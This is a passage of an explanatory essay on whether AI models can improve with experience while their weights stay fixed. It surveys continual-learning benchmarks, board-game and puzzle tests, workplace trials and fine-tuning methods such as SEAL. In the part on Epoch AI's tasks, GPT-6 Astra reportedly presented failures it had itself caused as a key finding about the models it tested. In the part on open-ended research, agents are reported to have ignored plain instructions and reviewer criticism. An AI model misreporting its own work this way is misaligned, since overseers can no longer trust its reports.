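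Products have begun to work this way. OpenAI says that summaries in its coding tool Codex can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves, which was Patel's complaint about Claude Code. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature that keeps notes from one context window to the next and leaves the earlier windows searchable, so the model can look up a test result that it never wrote down. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work using its own notes. Because storage is cheap, the record can be any length, but the model can bring together only a limited amount of it at one time.

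### What a summary leaves out

Like a chain of thought, a summary can't add information about the world to what the context and the weights already held. It is also much shorter than the context, so it usually contains a good deal less information. This loss is harmless if the model drops only what it will never need, but the model writes the summary before it knows what the next task will be, so it may drop something that task requires.

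Searching the log makes up for this when the missing piece is a fact in one place, such as a test result. It helps much less with the tacit knowledge that Epoch AI admits is hard to keep in text. For example, if Patel has accepted or rejected 200 five-minute clips over six months, a model might sum up those decisions as "prefers tension, dislikes long set-ups". That summary is accurate, but it doesn't help much with a clip that has a rather long set-up and a very good ending. The acceptable length of a set-up depends on how good the ending is, and the 200 decisions contain a lot of evidence about that trade-off. No single decision contains the answer, so the model would have to compare many of them at once instead of searching for a passage, much as the models in *ATLAS* did with their labelled examples.

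Transcripts of all 200 clips would come to about 200,000 tokens, which would easily fit in a current model's context window. The clips run to nearly 17 hours, or about 17 million tokens at Patel's figure of a million per hour of video, which is more than any leading model can process at once. The transcripts leave out the pauses, the faces and the timing of the cuts, which are a large part of what an editor learns to judge.

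## Whether models improve with practice

A model can do better on later tasks than on earlier ones without having learned anything, because the later tasks may be easier. A new model may also beat an old one on its first attempt but learn nothing afterwards. The clearest experiments therefore run one model twice on the same tasks, with and without its earlier experience, and count only the difference in results as learning. The weights stay fixed in all the experiments below, so a model can keep what it learns only in its context, notes or files.

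### What experience adds to a score

*Continual Learning Bench*, from June 2026, has six tasks. Each is a sequence of 12 to 120 problems that share a structure the model has to discover.

In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. It has to find out, for example, that a column called "vrf" marks verified purchases, and that electronics prices are in cents while other prices are in dollars. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores the fraction of the 15 queries that the agent didn't use, and a wrong answer scores zero.

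The benchmark's measure of learning is the normalised gain:

gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 per database question when it kept its experience and 0.205 when it started each question afresh. The maximum is 1, so it gained 0.346 out of a possible 0.795, or about 44%. Dividing by the possible gain allows a fair comparison between models that start from different levels.

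Across all six tasks, the best average gain was 25.4%. Sonnet 4.6 achieved it by simply keeping its whole history in its context. Applying the formula to the published totals for that system gives these gains for each task:

| Task | Problems | What a learner can carry forward | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales forecasting | 12 | Earlier sales data, growth rates | 71% |
| Database questions | 40 | The meaning of tables and columns | 25% |
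| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 24% |
| Bug fixing | 19 | Where things are in the code, how to run its tests | 23% |
| Survival estimates | 20 | How different studies of one disease fit together | 7% |
| Poker | 120 | The opponents' habits | 3% |

Sales forecasting raises the average a good deal, and the other five tasks average only 16%. In sales forecasting, the agent sees one store's figures for one year at a time and doesn't receive the older files again. An agent that has kept them can fit a much better statistical model, but it may not have become a better forecaster. Experience added almost nothing in poker, where the agent has to change how it plays, for instance by betting more on good hands against an opponent who never folds. So the models gained most where it helps to keep data, and least where they had to use experience to change how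 they act.

A gain of 100% isn't a realistic target. Even somebody who knows the database perfectly needs a query to count the verified purchases, and the poker maximum comes from a simulated expert who knows every opponent's strategy from the first hand. Nobody knows how much of the remaining three-quarters a good human learner would capture, because the benchmark has no human results yet. Snorkel AI, which hosts the benchmark, is working on human results for some of the tasks.

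### Notepads, Mem0 and ACE

Keeping the whole history is the crudest form of memory, and the researchers planned to compare it with more sophisticated ones. With the notepad, the model updates structured notes at every turn and receives them at the start of the next step. Mem0 is software that automatically extracts memories at each step, stores them, and retrieves the ten most relevant for the next one. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and revises it after each problem. The test also included Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which hold one long conversation and compact it when it gets too long.

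GPT-5.4 ran with most of these, so they can be compared directly. Its gain was 20.1% with plain context and 20.2% with Mem0, but 14.6% in Codex, 8.6% with ACE and 7.8% with the notepad. ACE was the most expensive, at about $63 for a full run, compared with $18 for plain context.

The researchers conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, which is true of ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 is at least level with plain context. By late November, slightly different figures on *Continual Learning Bench*'s public leaderboard put Mem0 ahead, at 22.4% to 18.9%. The test sequences also favor plain context, because a few dozen problems produce a much shorter history than months of work would. Once the history no longer fits in the context, some system has to select what to keep.

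The differences between systems are uncertain too. The researchers ran each stateful system five times (Codex only once) but measured its stateless score a single time. If that score happened to be high or low, the gain changes but the published error margins don't widen. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) avoids this by averaging five stateless runs.

Results on later models are scarce. The leaderboard still lists the original twelve systems, the newest of which is Claude Opus 4.7, from April. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) reused the six tasks in October, but mixed them with a seventh into a single stream and warns that its results aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

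Memory sometimes made a model worse. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (a unit of betting) when it started each hand afresh, but 115 when it had a notepad. This is plausibly because the model drew firm conclusions from a few hands and kept applying them, a pattern the researchers saw elsewhere in the benchmark.

The database task tests for this. After question 20, the researchers migrate the database. They add a column with new electronics prices but leave the old one in place, so an agent that relies on what it learned earlier gets an outdated price and no error message. They also rename one table and split the dates in another into years and months. Agents commonly kept early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. The invoice assistant would make the same mistake if its notes still gave a limit of €10,000 after the company had raised it.

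Some agents had the opposite problem and overreacted to the latest result. In the sales task, one agent decided it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and flattened its forecast to about 228 a year for the next five years. When the overall score fell from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided it had predicted too few, and forecast growth from 321 to 580 a year. Both times, it gave a single score more weight than several years of sales data.

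An agent can also record the right information and then not use it. By the fifteenth clinical study in the survival task, one agent had seen how earlier studies measured family history, cognitive test scores and a blood protein. The fifteenth study lacked those measurements, and 28 patient groups depended on them. The agent decided that the definitions of these groups belonged to another study, submitted the same three survival figures for every group, and scored close to zero.

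### Research projects and office work

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) compared agents doing machine-learning research with and without their earlier experience. Five agents built predictive models for short series of related problems, such as forecasting traffic in different cities' sensor networks. Each series had three to five problems, with 30 minutes for each. In one condition the agent kept its session and files from one problem to the next, and in the other it started each problem with a clean workspace.

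All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their experience. A quarter of the way through the time limit, their best solutions scored an average of 24 points higher than without it, on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the average difference had shrunk to 1.2 points. Sonnet 4.6 was the only agent whose final results clearly improved, by 7.6 points. The others changed by less than a point, and the two that did best without experience, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did slightly worse with it.

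The early lead came mostly from the first attempt. Kimi K3, for example, produced a working solution about nine minutes sooner when it could draw on its earlier sessions. When Qin and colleagues counted only the improvement after an agent's first solution, none of the five did better with experience than without. The agents had kept usable code and an idea of where to begin, which helps when time is short, but they hadn't become better at improving a solution. The one sign that gains accumulated came from artificial datasets that shared a hidden structure, where the lead was larger on later problems than on the first for every agent except Sonnet. Most of the comparisons rest on one pair of runs, so the smaller differences mean little.

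Another experiment, on energy data, tested what the agents' notes contributed. Each agent started afresh but received cards on which agents had summarised earlier experiments, with the evidence for each claim, how confident they were, and when the lesson might fail. Some agents received cards from an unrelated series instead. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved the final results about as much as the relevant ones did, so an improvement after adding notes doesn't prove that the agent learned from their content. Perhaps any careful set of notes reminds an agent of good research habits.

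Relevant cards could also do harm. One very specific set led Sonnet to keep using a weaker kind of model. Qin and colleagues also cite Shu and colleagues' *AgentCL* (June 2026), which tests memory on controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks, to support the point that keeping experience doesn't necessarily help.

The largest test of this kind, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), provides less evidence about learning than its name suggests. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five linked assignments from one job. In one task, the agent works for a team whose chip uses an old processor design. It has to find out which later bug fixes affect the chip, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt and test the fixes, show which ones matter for security, and write a list of known faults for customers. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next.

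In October, Claude Code with Opus 5 had the best result of 17 systems. It passed 42.2% of the assignments on the first try. With feedback and a second try, it passed 47.7% and completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. Across the systems, feedback and a second try raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points. But correcting a piece of work after feedback is different from doing the next piece better. To measure whether the systems do the next piece better, the researchers would have to compare them with systems whose memory is reset before each task. They describe this comparison but did not run it.

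The low completion rates don't show a failure to learn either. Any assignment an agent doesn't reach counts as failed, so the pass rate has to fall from one level to the next. When Opus 5 reached a later assignment, it passed 66% to 85% of the time, depending on the assignment, compared with 86% for the first. But later assignments have more criteria, and the agent reaches them only in tasks that suit it, so these percentages don't show whether experience helped.

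Exam scores depended substantially on the harness. Six models each ran in two harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With feedback, they passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in one and 16.8% in the other.

### A board game in July and October

Over several months, Epoch AI has tested several generations of models on Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have learned it in training. The test covers the game's opening segment, which has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. Agents can consult the rules and write notes. Only their last few playthroughs count, so they can use the earlier ones to experiment.

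Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement when each played the game 30 times. The latest Claude and GPT models scored higher than those of a year earlier, but they did so from the start.

The main mistake GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made was tactical. In this game, damage (called fatigue) removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert deals with threats early and loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue, so a day lasts about 15 rounds. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round. The two models lost 2.1, so their days lasted fewer than eight rounds, and they repeated this mistake game after game.

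The models also explored too little. Players build their own deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may be able to score twice as much as the worst. There are 32 basic types of deck, but the models kept returning to a few. Older models tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. A model can't work out how good an untried deck is by reasoning about past games, so without experimenting it doesn't get the experience it needs.

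Epoch AI also gave the agents a strategy guide by an experienced player. It helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, although a later version with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions helped more. More detail also helped in *AhaBench* (2026), which tested models on groups of related problems. GPT-5.4 solved 56.5% of the problems unaided, 73.9% after seeing the answer to a related problem, and 95.7% after seeing a complete worked procedure. For Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, the figures were 15%, 25% and 85%. Models can therefore make good use of a procedure they are given, but to improve through practice they have to write it themselves.

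By October, some models had begun to improve with practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a stricter measure of learning introduced in late July. One set of runs allows ten playthroughs and another only two, and each run's score is the better of its last two playthroughs. The learning score is the ten-playthrough score minus the two-playthrough score. For the models available in July, it was either negative or too small to distinguish from zero. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, in one version of the test, and other frontier models achieved two or three more. Since each model is compared only with itself, a higher starting level can't explain the result.

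These gains are about as large as the effect of some technical settings. Agents fill their context several times in each playthrough, so the harness has to compact it. When the harness did this at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of the context window, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Epoch AI now uses 250,000 tokens for every model except the Fable series.

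In September, Epoch AI also banned a card after GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped because the model had used it to bypass much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human player had found the same trick, but earlier models had played the card and had not found this use for it. Epoch AI wanted to measure all-round learning rather than the discovery of one trick, and it checked that the ban made no significant difference to several other strong models. The decision is reasonable for a benchmark, but in real work, finding a shortcut that others have overlooked is among the most valuable things a worker can learn.

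For comparison, fifteen people from the researchers' personal and professional networks played a text version of the game under similar conditions, for $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. Thirteen stayed in the study, and the best of them achieved all 21 objectives. With the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models began to score above the median person on average, and occasionally matched the best person. These scores measure how well they play rather than how fast they learn. People can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI measured their learning as the difference between their first two playthroughs and their last two. This may overstate how much they learned, because they knew that the early games didn't count, although the records show that they took those games seriously.

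Generality Labs, an outside auditor that Epoch AI hired, reviewed the first version of the test in July. It praised the game as a benchmark but thought the set-up might hide some of the models' ability to learn. Agents left contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes in their notes, so the auditor suggested forcing them to reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction. Epoch AI declined because keeping good notes without being told to is part of what it wants to measure. Both positions are reasonable, but a company that uses an agent can make these changes, so the published scores probably understate what a well-designed system could learn.

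### Retained experience and reasoning effort in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series of puzzles that Lambert cited, tests learning over a shorter period. It consists of small turn-based games with a series of levels and no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public played the games first, to establish how many actions a typical person needs. The test counts a model's actions as well as its successes, because each action gives the model more experience, and a fast learner needs less of it.

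OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, and listed 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness. ARC Prize confirms the 99.9%, but in the standard harness it uses for every company's models, Astra's best score was 62.7%, which is still a large advance.

The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps. In the standard one, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's version preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

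| Reasoning effort | Only its own notes | Reasoning state preserved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When Astra had only its notes, more reasoning effort helped a lot, apart from an odd dip at low effort. But even at maximum effort, it did far worse than the same model with its earlier work intact and its reasoning effort set to none. In this test, then, more reasoning made up for only some of the lost experience. The weights were fixed in both cases, so the result supports better memory but not necessarily weight updates.

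Even so, ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and more compact than similar notes by other models. Astra invented a shorthand that resembles algebra for recording objects, rules, positions and unfinished plans. One entry, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Another gives the turn number and the player's coordinates, direction and what they are carrying. Such notes work well because these games follow fixed rules that a few symbols can capture. A video editor's sense of when a scene drags would be much harder to write in this form.

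In a different harness that let it run code, Astra stored what it learned as programs. For a maze game, it first wrote a route finder, then added the rules for fighting guards, and then a model of the guards' patrols. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. This resembles Mowshowitz's idea for the saxophone, in which the skill ends up in software outside the model. The checking program also addresses the problem with the migrated database, because it can show that a stored belief is no longer true.

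With OpenAI's harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world faster than most people. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models could finish the games. It also notes that the games are closed and deterministic, unlike most of the real world.

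### Whether newer models learn better

Newer and stronger models have not always gained more from experience. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with plain context, less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, less than the 16.4% of the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. In the research tasks, experience improved the final results of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol less than those of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Strong models may gain less partly because they already do well on their first attempt, but the first two comparisons use the normalised gain, which corrects for this.

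Results from games suggest the opposite. Anthropic reported in June that when its models could save notes to files while playing the card game Slay the Spire, Claude Fable 5 improved three times as much as Opus 4.8. Epoch AI has seen more capable models write better notes and earn higher learning scores. The models in *Continual Learning Bench* all date from April or earlier, so the two sets of results may differ only because they come from different generations of models. Running Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra on the benchmark's six tasks would help settle this.

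So the optimists have good reason to say that models can improve with practice even though their weights are fixed, and that this ability grew quickly during 2026. But their case for long jobs also requires models to keep improving, since an employee who stops improving after the first week is not much use to Patel. Few of these experiments run long enough to test whether models do. Over the summer, Epoch AI tried runs of 18 playthroughs and found that the extra games made little difference. It stopped those runs in September because of their cost, so nobody knows whether Opus 5.5 would keep improving after its tenth game.

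## How much work models do without learning on the job

A model that stops improving early could still do a job if it started out good enough. Amodei expects this to be true in much of the economy, but Patel told him in February 2026 that he doubted AI would change the world hugely unless it could learn on the fly. If a lack of experience is what holds models back, they should do well at work a newcomer can do and fail mainly at work that takes months to learn.

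### Software and proofs

By late 2026, coding agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes a much bigger project. An Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder, which suits a newcomer because there are no earlier decisions to respect. The model directed more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop, with windows, a login screen and its own drivers.

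In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, the proof was first 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. At ten tokens a line, the first version would be 174 million tokens long, so no model can have had all of it in its context window at once. Lean lets a model work in pieces, because once it accepts an intermediate result, later steps can use that result without anyone remembering its proof. The growing proof serves as a memory outside the model, and it is more trustworthy than notes because Lean has checked it.

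Anthropic can't have trained Claude on a known solution, because none existed. But it could have trained the model on related problems or updated its weights between attempts, and the length of the proof and Alpoge's involvement don't show whether it did. So the proof is good evidence of what AI can do without months in a job, but weaker evidence that fixed weights were enough. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system from an organisation called PSI, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a smaller result, a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing, by its third day.

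These results don't answer an argument that the journalist Timothy B. Lee made in May, because a mathematician can find a proof without making new observations of the world. In *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, Lee describes showing ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an essay he had never published. ChatGPT named him as the author but couldn't explain what in the text pointed to him. The model had developed a feel for his style in training, and Lee argues that models have no reliable way to develop such a feel for data they first see in use, something scientists do all the time when they run experiments.

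### Epoch AI's own tasks

Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do. The October round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new hire would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help. A model's score is the share of criteria it met from the list Epoch would use to judge an employee's work, so 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

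*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

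If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's new version closed about half of the gap to 100% within weeks. No model in either round had a chance to learn on the job, so much of what was missing in October was something a developer could supply before release.

Models could have avoided some failures without knowing anything about Epoch. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. This showed weak judgement, since any careful researcher could have caught the mistake on the first day. In November, models also relied on their first attempts and reused existing ideas.

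Other failures are harder to classify. Models struggled to pick out the key findings from research, which takes both judgement and some sense of what Epoch's readers already know. An employee learns this over months, and a new hire's briefing may not cover it.

The chart that Fable 5.1 made in October looks more like a failure to learn. The model had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered graph, while a staff designer given the same task drew a simple one. Hong and colleagues say models were generally worse at picking up patterns from examples. In November, models also preferred their own output to better human work, which would hinder any kind of learning. A model that can't identify why the designer's chart is better can't write itself useful notes, and it would choose the wrong training examples if it had to pick its own.

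None of this shows how the models would do in their sixth month, when somebody at Epoch would have corrected a lot of charts.

### When the records are there

Missing context is a more obvious possible cause of failure in work that depends on a company's files. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, built AA-Briefcase from thousands of Slack messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files, grouped into sets that each represent a project of several weeks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that in June the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models overlooked relevant files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that can be found only by combining several sources.

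The information was in the files, but the model received the whole project at once. Someone who had been there for those weeks would have known which remarks mattered when they heard them. Experience might have helped the model here, even without adding any facts.

A newer test, GDPx, also makes models look for what they need. One of its finance tasks gives the model about 2,000 files from an imaginary private equity deal. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the best model completed 12% of the work when GDPx came out on November 2, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. By late November GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead, though *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls that model bad at software engineering.

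Models can also find the right fact without recognising its importance. For *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026), researchers had agents reproduce published astronomy. In one case, 12 versions of an analysis on the same data gave estimates from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only one version matched the published value of about 2.70. Matching it required a small correction that the original paper states, but the agents didn't recognise its importance until they saw how it changed the result.

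The clearest failure to respond to experience comes from August. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes giving agents six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then reviewed the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with a $3,000 budget, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, and the reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. AI reviewers had already raised many of the same faults, but the agents responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction, then stopped with more than half their budget unspent. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach, but that can't explain why the agents ignored plain instructions about length.

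### What separates the two kinds of work

| Work | Where the needed information is | Who or what checks it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riemann hypothesis | In the problem and published mathematics | Lean, at every step | Proved |
| Operating system from an empty folder | Mostly public | The computer, whenever the code runs | Working prototype |
| AA-Briefcase projects | Scattered over thousands of files | A grader, afterwards | 3% fully solved in June |
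| Chart in Epoch's style | In examples, and in the designers' taste | A grader, afterwards | Below standard |
| Unpublished research questions | Partly in experiments still to run | AI reviewers, then the authors | Rejected |

Models succeed when the problem is self-contained and a machine can check each step, but they do much worse when the goal depends on someone's taste or on details nobody has put together. This is roughly what Patel would predict, since people learn such tastes and connections on the job.

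But differences in training could also explain the pattern. Reinforcement learning relies on checkable tasks, so models get a lot of practice at them. Models may be bad at charts in Epoch's style because no program can grade such charts, in which case better training before release might fix the problem. The 17-point rise from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 fits this explanation well.

Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* collects users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra. One user had worked on a mathematics project with Opus 5.5 for two months before Astra finished it. At Every, a company of 30 people that tried the model on its daily work, nobody loved it. Mowshowitz thinks Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to tell what the user wanted, a weakness he had believed was in the past. A weakness that comes back in a new version has something to do with how the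 developer trained that version.

The Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, offers a cleaner check. In its first results, from 2025, the best agent matched a professional on 2.5% of projects. Dan Hendrycks, one of the researchers, blamed weak visual skills and the lack of long-term memory, which keeps AI from learning on the job, according to Finance.ua's *GPT-5, Grok и Gemini не справились с реальными задачами фрилансеров*. In 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about twice the figure for Opus 4.8. Better models and better harnesses had raised the score about sixfold. Models still failed on 84% of the projects, but learning on the job can't be the main thing they lacked there, because a freelancer working from a brief for a new client has also had little time to learn that client's habits.

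### METR's developers

For a while, the best-known measurement of AI at work suggested that it made people slower. In 2025, METR studied experienced open-source developers working on projects they already knew well, randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI tools. Domenic, a participant who worked on jsdom, a reimplementation of much of a web browser, reports that developers took 19% longer with AI over 246 tasks (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 40%), although they believed it had made them faster.

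Patel raised this study with Amodei. It fits Patel's view, since the developers had years of knowledge about their projects that the models lacked, but it would fit equally well if the models of early 2025 just weren't very good.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, but by February so many developers were refusing to work without AI that METR (2026) called the data unreliable. The refusals probably made AI look less helpful than it was. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a 6% speedup overall, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR thought developers were probably getting more of a speedup by early 2026, but considered its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).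 The change from slower to faster may partly reflect differences in developers and tasks between the two experiments. If the change is real, the likely causes are better models and more practised users, because the models still weren't retaining what they learned about the projects.

Amodei estimated in February that coding models sped up Anthropic's work by 15–20% in total, up from 5% six months earlier. By June, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The two figures measure different things, and Amodei warns against treating lines of code as productivity. Outsiders can't easily check either figure. METR saw internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

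### Why companies adopt AI slowly

Amodei blames part of the delay on company procedures. Claude Code is easy to set up, he says, but a large food company will adopt it many months after a start-up does. The food company's lawyers and security staff have to approve the tool, and its leaders have to explain the expense and roll it out to perhaps 3,000 developers.

Patel calls this kind of explanation "cope". Hiring people is risky and difficult, yet companies do it constantly and pay over $50 trillion a year in wages. An AI should be easier to bring in than a person, because it could read a company's whole Slack history in minutes and every copy of a proven model is equally good.

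Procedures explain why two companies adopt the same tool at different times, but not why Patel, who has no procurement department, still employs video editors. Epoch AI's experience also suggests that procedures are not the whole explanation. It dropped a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Adoption there followed quality almost at once, without any learning on the job.

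Amodei stressed computer use more than any other obstacle. He recalled that models had gone from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol reached 82% on a separate test by the company Browser Use. Patel still had no AI editor that month, so computer use was probably not his main problem.

Reliability matters more. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would send back work that meets 65% of its standard, and someone would then have to find and fix each mistake. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real use than benchmarks imply. He also says that between June and October, the length of task OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than popular forecasts assumed. Unreliability and a lack of learning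 are hard to tell apart from the outside, because employees usually learn to stop making a mistake within a few months. Some work also can't be done on a computer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, notes that in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many.

### Isolating the effect of learning

To separate learning from ability, an employer could score a person and a model on the same kind of work on their first day and again after six months. If H stands for the person's score, M for the model's, and the subscripts for months,

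H₆ − M₆ = (H₀ − M₀) + [(H₆ − H₀) − (M₆ − M₀)]

The first term, in round brackets, is the gap on the first day. The term in square brackets is the part of the gap that comes from the person having learned more than the model. Suppose a model starts at 82%, as Fable 5.2 did at Epoch, and never improves, while an employee reaches 100%. If the employee also started at 82%, learning explains all 18 points of the final gap. If the employee started at 95%, learning explains only 5 points, and closing the other 13 would take a better model.

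Even a large learning gap wouldn't show that the weights have to change. To test that, the employer would need three copies of one model with the same tools, permissions and corrections. One copy would start afresh each day, a second would keep its full records and notes, and a third would do the same but also train on its experience. All three would then do new work for the same manager. If the second copy did as well as the third, the result would support Amodei's view even for a job like video editing. The trial would have to last for months, and the model's developer would probably have released a better one by the end.

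## Methods that store new information inside the model

To run that trial, the employer would need a way to turn each day's work into changes inside the third copy. Researchers have tried many methods, which differ in what the model trains on, how many of its weights change, and whether the change lasts beyond the current task.

### Training on new text

Ordinary fine-tuning takes the same kind of step as pre-training, but on a small amount of new text:

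θ ← θ + η ∇ log p(text | θ)

Here θ is the weights, p is the probability the model gives the text, ∇ is the direction of change that raises log p fastest, and η is the step size. To save memory, developers often freeze the original weights and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of numbers added to those weights.

Training on a passage makes its exact wording more probable, but may do little to help the model answer questions about its content. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, using Qwen2.5-7B and short encyclopedia passages. The model correctly answered 32.7% of the questions about a passage it had not seen, and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage.

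Their method, SEAL, has the model write better training material first:

1. The model reads a passage and lists several of its implications. The researchers call this list a self-edit.
2. A training program fine-tunes an adapter on the passage and the self-edit.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Of several self-edits for the same passage, the one that led to the best score becomes a training example, so the model learns to write more like it.

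For the signature rule, a self-edit might include "An invoice for €12,400 needs two signatures" and "One manager alone can release €9,900".

When the model wrote implications without any practice at step 4, its score rose to 39.7%. After two rounds of practice on 50 passages each, it reached 47.0%, compared with 46.3% using implications written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. When the model was trained on 200 passages together, SEAL scored 43.8% and the small model's own unpractised implications gave 41.0%. GPT-4.1's gave only 39.4%, so a stronger model evidently doesn't always write better training material for a weaker one.

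With SEAL, a model can also choose how it is trained. On simplified ARC puzzles, Llama 3.2 1B chose which rotated or flipped copies of the examples to train on, and the learning rate. After practice, 72.5% of its choices led to the right answer, compared with 20% before practice. It solved none of the puzzles when it only had the examples in context. But the researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and settings chosen by people solved all of them.

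SEAL's main failure is forgetting. As the model took in one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually fell. The method is also slow, because evaluating one self-edit means training and testing a fresh copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Step 3 also needs questions with known answers, which a finance manager's remark doesn't include.

### A teacher with the answer in its context

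Lampinen et al. and Park et al. found that models generally use a new fact better when it is in their context than after fine-tuning on it. Self-distillation uses this difference to train the model. One copy of the model has the new information in its context, and another copy without it learns to respond as the first does.

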